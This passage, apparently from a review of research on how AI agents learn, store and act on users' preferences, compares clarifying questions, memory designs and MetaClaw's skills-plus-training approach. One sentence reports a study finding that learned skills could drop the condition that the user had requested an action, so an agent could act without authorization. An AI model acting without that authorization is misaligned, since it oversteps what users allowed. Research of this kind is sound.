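In some tests, current agents ask questions more often than Claude Code did in SWE-chat, where it asked in 3% of turns, but they often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. In addition, 9% of the answers contradicted the task and so could mislead the agent.

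In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents seldom asked about constraints the user had left unclear, such as which operations were allowed. The paper advises users to state such limits before handing over the task, but reports no test of that advice.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as follows:

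value = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result without asking

A question is worthless if every possible answer would lead to the same action. To train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on this principle, researchers removed some of the details from detailed image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Some simulated users ran out of patience early, so the model had to ask about important details first. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, participants matched a reference image more closely with the trained model than with the untrained one, in less time and with fewer questions. This is good evidence from real users, but it concerns the details of single images, and the model did not have to remember anything about the person.

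How much a question burdens the user also depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with another task, and an agent that asks can continue with other work while it waits for an answer.

None of this helps an agent that doesn't recognize that its notes may be out of date. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) use contradictions to decide when the agent should ask. When a user's statement conflicts with a stored preference, their system estimates the probability that each of five responses is right: keeping the old note, adding a new one, limiting the old one to certain situations, replacing it, or setting the new claim aside until something confirms it. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the agent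 asks the user, though no more than about once in twelve interactions. They also prove that asking is worthwhile when the burden of the question plus the chance of a misleading answer is less than the chance of error without asking.

In simulated conversations, CAPTURE took 3.4 turns to adapt to a change, and a memory that favoured the latest statements took 2.8. The faster memory accepted 41.2% of remarks that did not signal a real change, such as sarcasm and typing errors, compared with 8.9% for CAPTURE. Removing the questions modestly reduced the share of real changes that the agent followed, by 3.6 points from 83.5%.

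Hossain and colleagues also replayed the histories of 40 people who had used a neutral assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. The participants rated CAPTURE's replies 4.1 on average, against 3.8 for a memory in which each new statement replaced the one it contradicted. In the replay, however, the answers to CAPTURE's questions came from the participants' stored labels and were never wrong.

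### How often preferences change

*HorizonBench* includes one of the few measurements of preference drift in real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants repeatedly described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and named six preferences it might affect. They rated these preferences on a seven-point scale before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Participants chose preferences they expected to change, mostly about everyday matters such as food, daily routines and planning. Preferences about how an agent formats its answers may well be more stable.

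The benchmark uses simulated users with six months of conversation each. The users mention events in their lives but don't say how these changed their preferences. For example, one becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct advice instead of Socratic questions. All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly.

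The effect of drift was smaller than these results suggest. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers were the outdated option, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty had other causes, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

A more informative test used 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. PAHF's simulated users provide such a sentence whenever the agent gets something wrong, so its results provide little evidence about how agents handle changes that users never mention.

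### Moving averages: PAMU

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, track gradual changes with numbers instead of notes. Their method, PAMU, scores five features after every turn: tone, emotion, length, density of information and formality. For each score p_t at turn t, it keeps two averages:

recent average = mean of the last W scores

long-term average = β × previous long-term average + (1 − β) × p_t

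PAMU then combines the recent and long-term averages, with weights λ and 1 − λ, and turns the result into an instruction such as "length: brief". If the gap between the averages is large relative to how much they normally vary, PAMU treats it as a change of preference and triggers an update.

Sun and colleagues give an example of a user who wants short, funny answers at first and detailed ones from the third turn. The length scores are 0.18, 0.16, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.69. With W = 2, β = 0.8 and equal weights, values chosen here for illustration, the mixed estimate is only 0.27 in the third turn and 0.55 in the fifth. PAMU divides the scale into thirds, so it would request a brief answer in the third turn and a medium one in the fifth. Smoothing limits the effect of one-off requests, but it also delays the response to a real change, and the gap test has to compensate for that delay.

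A more basic problem is that PAMU's scores come from the length and density of the agent's own answers. If an agent writes long answers that the user dislikes, the averages will record a preference for long answers until the agent happens to write shorter ones. Averages also can't represent an exception, such as preferring tea when sleepy.

The main tests measure how well models answer factual questions about long conversations, not how well they learn preferences. Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four existing memory systems, ran them with small, older models, and scored the answers by their overlap with reference answers. On questions about time, LLaMA-7B with the A-Mem memory improved from 17.6 to 23.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap. F1 scores on other questions barely changed. A-Mem kept about half of its gain on questions about time when the researchers fixed the style profile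 after five turns, which means much of the benefit did not come from tracking change.

Ten human annotators rated how well answers fitted the user, and their average rating rose from 2.2 to 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU. They rated only the five-turn conversation described above, in which the user says outright that the task is now serious and asks for more detail. A current model would probably give more detail without using any moving averages.

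### Records with evidence, scope and status: HabitusMem

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, keep the old preference and mark it as out of date. Their method, published in November 2026, treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user, each with its evidence, the situations it applies to and its current status. Kate's drinks might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
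|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Coke | Answer on day 1 | Generally | Active |
| Prefers tea | Correction on day 2 | When sleepy | Superseded |
| Prefers coffee | Correction on day 3 | When sleepy | Active |

The idea comes from Bayesian updating:

new belief ∝ likelihood of the latest observation × old belief, adjusted for possible change

HabitusMem uses a trained model, Qwen3.5-9B with an adapter, to write the records as text instead of calculating these probabilities. The evidence column is the only sign of how certain each record is, so the agent has to judge how differently to weigh one remark and ten repeated choices. For each new request, the model reads the raw history and writes a new set of records, including only those relevant to the request. An error in one set therefore doesn't carry over to the next, but each request takes roughly 17 seconds of extra computing time on one GPU.

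Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on PersonaMem-v2, which has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, some of which change. With a large Qwen model as the agent, HabitusMem scored 53.7%, compared with 48.9% for A-Mem, 47.0% for Mem0 and 44.6% without memory. Using the full history scored higher, at 56.9%. HabitusMem had been trained on the benchmark's training set, which may explain part of its lead over the other memory systems.

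HabitusMem had no such advantage on *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), where agents place orders and make bookings for simulated users. Its average reward with the Qwen agent was 0.329, only slightly above the 0.314 for a plain summary of the history, but it completed 13.1% of tasks in all four attempts, against 7.0% with the summary. Qwen3.5-9B, the model underlying HabitusMem's writer, also played the users and scored the results. In one example from the benchmark, a user's dietary preferences changed over time. An agent that kept a summary up to date did better than one that retrieved similar passages, because the retrieval system could not rank outdated passages lower.

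The gains on PersonaMem-v2 depended much more on choosing what to include for the user's current request than on keeping track of what had changed. When Lu and colleagues left out the training examples that taught the model to revise old beliefs, accuracy rose by 0.7 points with the Qwen agent and fell by 1.1 points with a DeepSeek agent. When they hid the current request from the writer, accuracy fell to 40.0% and 33.9%, respectively.

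Small constructed tests give more direct evidence on how the agents handle changed preferences. When a user had replaced one preference with another, both agents chose correctly in nine of ten cases. Plain notes without the extra columns worked almost as well, with eight of ten correct for the Qwen agent. When the user had asked the agent to stop using a preference without naming a new one, HabitusMem marked the old preference as retracted in all ten cases, but the Qwen agent answered only one correctly and the DeepSeek agent two.

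## Preferences that are stored but not acted on

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) used 1,000 preferences to measure how often agents remember what a user wants but fail to act on it. In one example, a user asks an agent to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The agent stores the allergy in memory, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

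### Two tests of the same preference

We can't tell from the pad thai alone whether the agent had lost its record of the allergy or failed to use it. Feng and colleagues therefore test each preference twice, in separate sessions. The Know test asks about it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The Act test gives the agent a task where the preference matters but isn't mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic. GPT-5 judges both tests. In the Act test, it compares the agent's answer with one from the same model without memory, and the agent passes only if its answer takes the preference into account in a way the other does not. GPT-5 could see which answer came from the agent with memory, but hiding this changed only 5% of its verdicts in a sample of 200.

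The users were 50 synthetic personas with 20 tested preferences each. Each preference came up in only one of about 80 conversations, so the agent had one chance to learn it. GPT-5 wrote each of these conversations in three versions. In the explicit version, the user states the preference as the main point. In the incidental version, the preference is a side detail of another task, like the allergy in the email. In the inferential version, the user gives clues to it without naming it, for example by describing watery eyes on windy days and asking for tablets that don't cause drowsiness.

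Feng and colleagues compared 16 systems that used five memory designs. Four were models that read the user's whole history. The other twelve all ran on GPT-4o-mini and used keyword search, embedding search, structured stores such as Mem0, or memory that the agent manages itself.

### From recall to action

The share of recalled preferences that an agent also acts on is its conversion rate (Feng and colleagues call it the utilization rate). Multiplying it by the recall rate gives the share of all preferences that pass both tests:

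overall rate = recall rate × conversion rate

When users stated their preferences explicitly, Mem0 recalled 977 of the 1,000 but failed to act on 273 of those. It acted on the other 704, so its conversion rate was 72.1% (704/977) and its overall rate was 70.4% (704/1,000). The table gives the same calculation for all three versions and includes Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which read the whole history, for comparison.

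| System and version | Recalled | Acted on, of those recalled | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, explicit | 99.3% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, incidental | 49.0% | 50.8% | 24.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, inferential | 80.4% | 62.3% | 50.1% |
| Mem0, explicit | 97.7% | 72.1% | 70.4% |
| Mem0, incidental | 30.9% | 45.6% | 14.1% |
| Mem0, inferential | 52.3% | 46.3% | 24.2% |

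Feng and colleagues report that, averaged over the three versions, the best systems acted on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged 65%, but it acted on more than four-fifths of the preferences it remembered when users had stated them outright. For preferences mentioned in passing, poor recall did at least as much damage as failure to act on what was recalled.

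The small model, GPT-4o-mini, acted on an average of 16.3% of what it recalled when it read the whole history, and 54.6% when it used short notes written by Mem0. Lack of room doesn't explain the lower figure, because the histories were about 30,000 tokens long and fitted easily into the model's context window. A note that states an allergy in one line is probably easier to act on than an old email.

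The Act test is harder to interpret than the Know test because some of the successes in the table may not depend on recall. In the incidental version, Claude 4.6 Sonnet passed the Act test for about 35% of the preferences it had failed to recall. The model may have picked up hints that it wouldn't report as facts about the user, or its answers may have matched the preference by chance.

### Health and emotional preferences

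In the systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, conversion rates were lowest for preferences about health and emotional matters. The table gives averages over the three versions. "Typical" preferences match a stereotype of the persona's background, and "atypical" ones contradict it.

| Type of preference | Mean of 12 memory systems | Mem0 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medical | 18% | 44.8% | 71.3% |
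| Therapy and emotional | 25% | 37.9% | 71.2% |
| Typical | 30% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 32% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Atypical | 34% | 63.7% | 67.0% |

Feng and colleagues suggest that such preferences take more reasoning to apply. A model needs some medical knowledge to connect a pollen allergy with a picnic, but hardly any to recommend a restaurant that serves the user's favourite food. The results for Claude 4.6 Sonnet fit this explanation, because this stronger model was better at applying stored health and emotional preferences than any other kind. The low rates may therefore be due more to the limits of a small model from 2024 than to the nature of health preferences.

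The stronger model still did badly with health matters that come up in passing, such as the peanut allergy. It recalled only 35 of 162 such preferences and acted on 20 of those 35. It passed the Act test in 61 cases, including those where its answer fitted a preference it hadn't recalled.

### Where the preference gets lost

An agent that has stored a user's peanut allergy can still recommend peanuts because the program did not retrieve the note, the model judged the note irrelevant, or the model gave the user's request more weight than the note. For example, pad thai often satisfies a request for a Thai dish, but it usually contains peanuts.

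To find the cause, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test, and reran the task with the original conversation given to the model. If the model now passed, they attributed the failure to retrieval (30.7% of cases). If it still failed, they gave it the preference in one sentence. They classified cases that passed only then as failures of comprehension (53.0%) and cases that still failed as failures of application (16.2%).

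The share of failures attributed to retrieval is probably too low. Mem0 stores short facts, not whole conversations, and the model had already passed the Know test with those facts. In many of the "comprehension" cases, Mem0 may well have held a usable sentence but not retrieved it for the task. If so, better retrieval could prevent up to 84% of the failures. The experiment covers only the final answers, so it can't show how many of the remaining 16% involved notes that the model judged irrelevant and how many involved notes that the task outweighed.

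Other tests also show large losses at retrieval. On one type of query in *PRAGMA* (2026), A-Mem preserved 99.1% of the relevant evidence but retrieved only 48.9%. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a relevant fact about the user had reached the model. In one of its 125 tasks, a user with a nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which normally contain almond flour. With the fact in its context, GPT-5-mini took it into account in 84.0% of tasks. When a system had to retrieve the fact, the best result was 16.0%, although most of these systems could state it when asked. When the model always saw a profile of up to 200 lines, the result was 68.8%. The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the request, so retrieval should fail less often on ordinary requests.

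Agents can also fail to use what they retrieve. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) had 40 people keep a diary with an AI companion for four months and collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier session. With all earlier conversations in its context, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of direct questions about those sessions correctly, but its normal replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. A good reply needn't mention every fact, so the gap overstates the problem, but only 22.2% of the replies showed any memory of the topic. In another run, a separate step picked out the right details and gave them to the model, which still left them out in 37 of 48 cases. These were facts about people's lives, and a model may treat an instruction such as "no bullet points" differently.

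Telling agents to use their memory more would cause the opposite error, where they use preferences that don't apply. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), models trailed people by about 40% in judging which of several stored preferences applied to a request. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, one model drifted towards party ideas because the user liked lively reunions. In the diary study, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation lower in the eight sessions where the companion brought up the past at a bad moment.

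### How VARS learns which notes to use

VARS (Vector-Adapted Retrieval Scoring), from *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, tries to improve retrieval by learning which cards have helped a particular user. A small model reads the conversation and writes the cards, each with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra: show each step". Cards that apply everywhere go straight into the prompt, up to a limit of ten. From the rest, the program selects up to 64 candidates by embedding similarity, scores them and adds the best three.

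A second model, the reranker, first rates how relevant each card is to the request. VARS then adds a bonus for the user:

score = relevance + z · v

Here v is a list of 256 numbers that represents the card, and z is a list of the same length that represents the user. It combines two vectors:

z = 2 × long-term vector + 5 × short-term vector

The long-term and short-term vectors both start at zero. The long-term vector carries over between sessions and is meant to capture lasting preferences. The short-term vector loses a tenth of its value at every turn and returns to zero when the session ends.

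The feedback comes from keywords in the user's next message. Words such as "redo" or "incorrect" give a reward r of −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" up to +1. After each turn, the program changes both vectors:

change = learning rate × g × (r − b) × (v_used − v_expected)

The baseline b is a running average of the user's past rewards. The vector v_used is the average of the cards in the prompt, and v_expected is the average of all candidates, weighted by their scores. A good reward moves the user's vectors towards the cards in the prompt, and a bad one moves them away. The gate g estimates how responsible retrieval was for the outcome. After a complaint, g is 0.9 if no retrieved card resembled the request, but 0.2 if one did, because the agent then probably had the right card and ignored it.

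Suppose there are only two cards, "write in prose" with v = (1, 0) and "number the steps" with v = (0, 1). The reranker scores them −1.2 and −1.0, so the agent numbers the steps, and the user replies "redo". Suppose also that b = 0 and the learning rates are those used in the experiments (0.01 for the long-term vector and 0.05 for the short-term one). If the gate is 0.9, the scores become about −1.09 and −1.11, and the prose card moves ahead after a single complaint. If the gate is 0.2, they become −1.18 and −1.02, and the agent keeps numbering the steps.

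### Small gains, and a puzzle about their source

The researchers tested VARS on MultiSessionCollab's mathematics tasks and on coding tasks, with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions each. The users' profiles averaged 43 preferences. Llama-3.3-70B played the users, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was the agent.

| Agent's memory | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | User's tokens per session |
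|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Session notes | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| All cards | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |
| Retrieved cards, no user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

VARS solved only 0.9 percentage points more tasks than an agent without memory. With VARS, the user wrote about 14 fewer tokens per session (roughly ten words) than with session notes. VARS and session notes did not differ significantly in tasks solved (p = 0.276). They did differ significantly in user tokens (p = 0.021) and in sessions that ran out of turns (p = 0.046), but only in one-sided tests, and the second difference would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

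VARS also showed little sign of learning over time. It solved 54.1% of tasks in the last 30 sessions, slightly less than its overall average. The later tasks may have been harder, since the agent with session notes fell further, to 51.8%.

The clearest contrast is with the retrieval agent without user vectors, which ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions. Given many cards, it asked needless questions or tried to satisfy every preference at once. The paper says the vectors prevent this, but the long-term vector can hardly have helped much. Its average length after 60 sessions was 0.0033, so if the card vectors have a length of about one, it could change a score by less than 0.01, too little to reorder the two cards in the example. The short-term vector adapts faster and has more weight in the score, so it may explain part of the difference. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini that switched off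 each vector in turn, the full system solved only six more of 150 tasks than the version with no vectors.

Keywords are also a fragile source of feedback. When the researchers added misleading negative words to the list and recalculated the updates from recorded sessions, the long-term vectors doubled in length and pointed in directions almost unrelated to their original ones. Even when the right card was retrieved, the small agent often treated its condition-and-action rules as background data rather than instructions. It followed notes in ordinary sentences more readily.

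VARS would also do little for the peanut allergy. Its vectors favour cards that have already led to good reactions, which suits a preference that comes up every day, such as one about numbered steps. An allergy may first matter months after the user mentions it, when there is no feedback to learn from.

For such cases, having a model judge every stored note against the request seems more promising. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that estimates how likely each past exchange is to be useful for the answer. On the 125 tasks that include the macaron request, the method ranked the right exchange among its top five in 115 cases, for less than one cent per request. GPT-5-mini then used the fact in 95 tasks (76.0%), so in at least 20 tasks it had the fact in its context but did not use it.

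## Skills learned from failures, with delayed fine-tuning: MetaClaw

When an agent has the right note in its context but doesn't act on it, a better note may not help, but training might. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine written notes with training. Their system turns failed tasks into written skills that take effect at once, and fine-tunes the model's weights later, while the user is asleep or busy elsewhere. They tested it on simulated office work, where the agent had to learn house rules such as backing up a file before changing it.

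### From a failed task to a skill

MetaClaw is a proxy that passes messages between the user's agent (here OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent) and the language model. It can therefore record every conversation and add text to the model's instructions without changing the agent.

Once enough tasks have failed, a second language model, the skill writer, receives the last 600 characters of the conversation and the first 500 of the agent's response for up to six of the failures. It also receives a list of existing skills that it must not duplicate. It then writes new skills that would have prevented the failures. Each skill has 6 to 15 lines of instructions, with an example and a mistake to avoid. One sample skill, "backup-before-modify", has the agent make and check a copy before every edit.

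Before the next task, the program compares embeddings to find the most relevant skills and puts their full text into the system prompt. The agent doesn't have to decide whether to open a skill, but the program can still miss a useful one. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a version of MetaClaw that chose a category of skills by keyword and then took skills in the order they were stored, up to a fixed number. With a large library, that version might never select some skills. They also found that skills written after 12 approved conversations could omit the condition that the user had asked for the action.

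MetaClaw adds skills but never edits or deletes them, so an outdated entry stays in the store alongside its replacement, as in the newer version of Mem0.

### Training while the user is away

In the slower loop, a process reward model scores the agent's responses, and a cloud service uses the scores to train an adapter with GRPO. The design draws on OpenClaw-RL, another system that trains an agent on its user's conversations. Loading new weights pauses the agent for several minutes, according to the software's GitHub page, aiming-lab's *MetaClaw* (2026). MetaClaw therefore waits for one of three signs that the user is away:

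- the sleeping hours the user has set, by default 23:00 to 07:00
- 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity
- a meeting in the user's Google Calendar

If the user comes back early, the program saves the unfinished batch and continues in the next gap. The user needs no GPU, but the conversations have to go to the training service, which must be able to train the model being used. Xia and colleagues set up training only for Kimi-K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, so their other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was given skills but was not trained.

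They don't explain where GRPO gets the several responses per request that it needs when the conversations are live.

### Which conversations count for training

Suppose the agent overwrites a file on Monday without a backup and gets a low score. The failure leads to the backup skill. Training on Monday's response would then penalize the model for a mistake that the skill already prevents. Xia and colleagues want to train the model for how well it works with its current skills, so they label each response with the version of the skill library in use at the time and discard responses that predate a new skill.

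This is a drawback because one user produces little data. Monday's low score might also have taught the model to make backups even when the program fails to retrieve the skill. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *CLaaS*. Their system stores past attempts and trains on them repeatedly, which they found critical for learning from few samples.

Xia and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much training data they discard. In one passage, the training buffer collects responses from several versions of the skill library, since the library may change more than once before the user is away long enough for training. In the next passage, and in their pseudocode, every new version empties the buffer. aiming-lab describes the software in the second way. Under that rule, if the last session of the day produces a new skill, there is nothing left to train on that night,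 so an agent that learns new skills every day might hardly ever train.

The pseudocode sends failed attempts to the skill writer and only the rest to the buffer. The model would then train mostly on fairly successful responses, which may leave GRPO few large differences in reward to learn from.

### Forty-four simulated workdays

No human users took part in the tests. Xia and colleagues wrote a benchmark, MetaClaw-Bench, with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Part I has 346 questions that get harder over 30 days. Part II covers 14 days and has 588 questions, made up of 434 multiple-choice questions and 154 file tasks, such as writing a log of the decisions in a set of documents. Programs check all the answers, and a file task counts as completed only if the file passes every check.

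The simulated user in Part II is Alex Zhang, a lead engineer at a fictional software company. The agent's instructions leave out five rules, which come into force one after another:

| Rule | In force from |
|---|---|
| Write dates and times in one exact format, with the +08:00 time zone | Day 1 |
| Start file names with the date | Day 4 |
| Include the creation time, author and status in every output file | Day 6 |
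| Make a backup before modifying a file | Day 8 |
| Add a line to a log after each completed task | Day 10 |

Xia and colleagues call these implicit preferences, but the feedback can be explicit. In their example, an agent that gets a date wrong is told the exact format it should have used. An agent with a notes file could write down such rules in five lines, much as the agents in MultiSessionCollab wrote down their users' complaints. The researchers didn't test such an agent, so their results don't show whether skills are better than notes.

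The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. For a multiple-choice question, the benchmark gives partial credit:

score = 1 − (options wrongly chosen + options wrongly left out) / number of options

An agent that chose options by tossing a coin would average 50% on the multiple-choice questions. Kimi-K2.5 without MetaClaw scored 21.1% on Part II overall. About three quarters of the questions were multiple choice, so its average on those can't have been higher than about 22%. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives at most 40%. Either the models often failed to give a valid answer, or the researchers scored more strictly than their formula suggests. If many answers were invalid, some of the improvement in accuracy may come from learning how to fill in the answer. The share of completed file tasks is easier to interpret.

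### What skills and training each added

| Model and condition | Part I accuracy | Part I files completed | Part II accuracy | Part II files completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

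On Part I, skills raised Kimi's accuracy by about seven points but did not change the share of file tasks it completed. Adding training raised that share from 2.0% to 16.5%. On Part II, skills also helped with file tasks. Kimi completed 28 of the 154 on its own, 52 with skills, and 80 with both skills and training, so each step added about the same number.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. In Part II, an agent mostly fails because it doesn't know a rule, which a skill can supply. The file tasks in Part I involve many steps that depend on each other, and an agent that knows every rule can still get one wrong.

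GPT-5.2 gained less from skills than Kimi did. Xia and colleagues suggest that a stronger model already has much of the knowledge the skills provide. If so, the much stronger models of late 2026 may gain even less. Xia and colleagues report one figure per condition and no margins of error. GPT-5.2's improvements on Part I are under three points and could be due to chance, but Kimi's largest improvements almost certainly are not.

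Xia and colleagues also point out that Kimi with the full system nearly matched GPT-5.2 on Part I (40.6% against 41.1%). It remained further behind on Part II. In the software's default settings, GPT-5.2 both writes the skills and scores the responses. If the researchers kept those settings, Kimi was learning partly from GPT-5.2.

Xia and colleagues never trained Kimi without skills, so we can't tell whether training needs the skills at all or whether, as they argue, the two reinforce each other.

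Training also had a small downside, as Kimi passed slightly fewer multiple-choice questions with the full system. The researchers attribute this to a shift towards working with files. It could be a mild case of the forgetting that surveys warn about, but the researchers didn't check whether the model got worse at anything outside the benchmark.

### Three hundred questions before the turn

On Part II, the full system's results improved slowly at first and then quickly:

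| Days | File tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | About 9% |
| 5–8 | 27–36% |
| 9–10 | 55–64% |
| 12 and 14 | 100% |

Xia and colleagues place the turning point at day 8. The agent answered 42 questions a day, so it had answered roughly 300 by then, about 80 of which were file tasks.

That is a lot for one person to supply. A user who has one session of 13 interactions each working day would need about 23 working days to reach 300 interactions. If only file tasks count, a user who has the agent change one file a week would need a year and a half. A skill, by comparison, can help with the next task.

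The figure of 300 is a rough estimate from a single run. Xia and colleagues say the turn came because training had collected enough data by then, but they don't report when the agent received its new weights. They also don't give daily results for the skills-only agent, which would show how much of the rise came from training. The completion rate had already tripled before day 8. Easier questions towards the end could also have contributed, although the last two rules took effect on days 8 and 10 and should have made the tasks harder.

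Every wrong answer in the benchmark also brought feedback, so with real users the same amount of learning would probably take longer.

### The backup file and the deployment log

Xia and colleagues describe two file tasks from Part I in detail. In one, GPT-5.2 has to mark two items as done on a project board and add the time of completion. Without MetaClaw, it overwrites the file directly and scores 0 because there is no backup. With MetaClaw, it has a skill learned from a single failure with a different file on day 2, "Always create .bak before modifying". It applies the skill on day 19, makes the backup and gets full marks.

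In the other task, Kimi has to add a record to a deployment log, a file that lists new releases of a piece of software. The record needs four fields: time, environment, status and changes made. Without skills or training, Kimi gives the time field the wrong name and leaves out the changes. The skills give it the right time format, but it still leaves out the changes and scores 0 again. After training, it fills in all four fields and also makes a backup.

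MetaClaw concludes that skills give the agent knowledge and training makes it use that knowledge reliably. That seems right for these two tasks, but the deployment-log task has little to do with learning a user's preferences. The task listed the four fields, so Kimi had failed to follow an instruction it could see, and training made it better at following instructions. A stronger model might have needed no training.

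The examples also come from different models, so they don't show that Kimi would have made the backup with a skill alone.

### When text does most of the work

Other experiments have found a different balance between text and training. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Within each setting, the agent could learn from earlier tasks by keeping past attempts in its context, by training its weights with GRPO, or by doing both.

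| What the agent used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 28.8% |
| Training only | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context (best version) | 49.4% |
| Both (best version) | 51.6% |

In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of the improvement came from putting past attempts in the context, and training added only 2.2 points to the best version. In MetaClaw, training contributed more than skills on Part I and about as much on Part II. One possible reason for the difference is that Mirtaheri and colleagues kept whole attempts, which show how to carry out a task from start to finish. A short skill gives only the rule, so the agent has to work out the rest.

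Records of the agents' actions support the idea that training improves reliability. With past attempts in its context, the agent wasted less time looking things up, but it also checked its work less often. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any test queries. After training, the agent resumed checking its work. For example, in an app task that involved splitting an electricity bill between roommates, it read its payment requests back before finishing.

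This took far more practice than a user could provide. The agent made attempts at each task in groups of 16, and a program graded every attempt.

Fallah and colleagues found that training the weights helped more with later tasks than learning in context did, and caused less forgetting. They used a single adversarial task, so this may not hold for ordinary work. The best division of learning between text and weights seems to depend on the task and on how much feedback is available.

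*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep some of the learning in text. It alternated between improving a model's prompts and training its weights, mostly on reasoning problems. Combining the two needed up to three times fewer samples to match the performance of training the weights alone. At equal performance, it also changed the model less, with up to 70% lower KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original.

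In one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, a model trained on mathematics in the usual way could then learn almost nothing about checking facts. A model trained with the combined method learned to check facts nearly as well as one without the mathematics training. This suggests that an agent serving one person for years should keep details that may change, such as how to name files, in text, where the user can also correct them. The researchers did not test this with users or preferences.

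### Office rules and personal taste

MetaClaw-Bench suits skills because its rules are clear and a program can check them. A preference for a warmer tone is neither clear nor checkable by a program. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) compared methods for learning skills on 20 tasks and found that skills worked best on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure and could make results worse on open-ended ones. Further rounds of revision helped mainly when the feedback came from outside rather than from the agent's own assessment.

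Even on practical tasks, agents don't always benefit from the skills they write. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks, write skills based on what happened, and then start again from scratch. The effects were mixed, and with OpenClaw, some runs did about as well as without skills while others did far worse.

The evidence for MetaClaw on other kinds of work is more positive, but it comes from MetaClaw's developers. Xia and colleagues added skills to an automated system that writes research papers, which had no user whose preferences it could learn, and the share of stages it had to repeat fell from 10.5% to 7.9%.

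Largely the same group later introduced another benchmark in *ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). On that benchmark, MetaClaw's skills made an agent's successes more consistent without lowering its accuracy. In a comparison of benchmarks, Ji and colleagues class MetaClaw-Bench as synthetic and as only partly covering preferences that users don't state.

A week after the paper came out, the developers gave MetaClaw a separate memory for the user's preferences and facts about their projects. A copy of the project's later documentation on Ecosyste.ms (2026), a directory of open-source software, dates the addition to 25 March 2026. The memory is distinct from skills, which hold instructions for how to do things. The user has to switch the memory on, and the paper's experiments did not include it.

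## Skills written from one user's corrections

MetaClaw writes skills after an agent fails at tasks. An agent can also write them from a user's corrections, but one correction often mixes a lasting preference with a detail of the current request. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Make this shorter. Include Paris and the Louvre." If the agent stores the whole message as a skill, the Louvre may turn up in the user's next email. If it stores nothing, the next text will be too long again.

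### How SkillGrain sorts a correction

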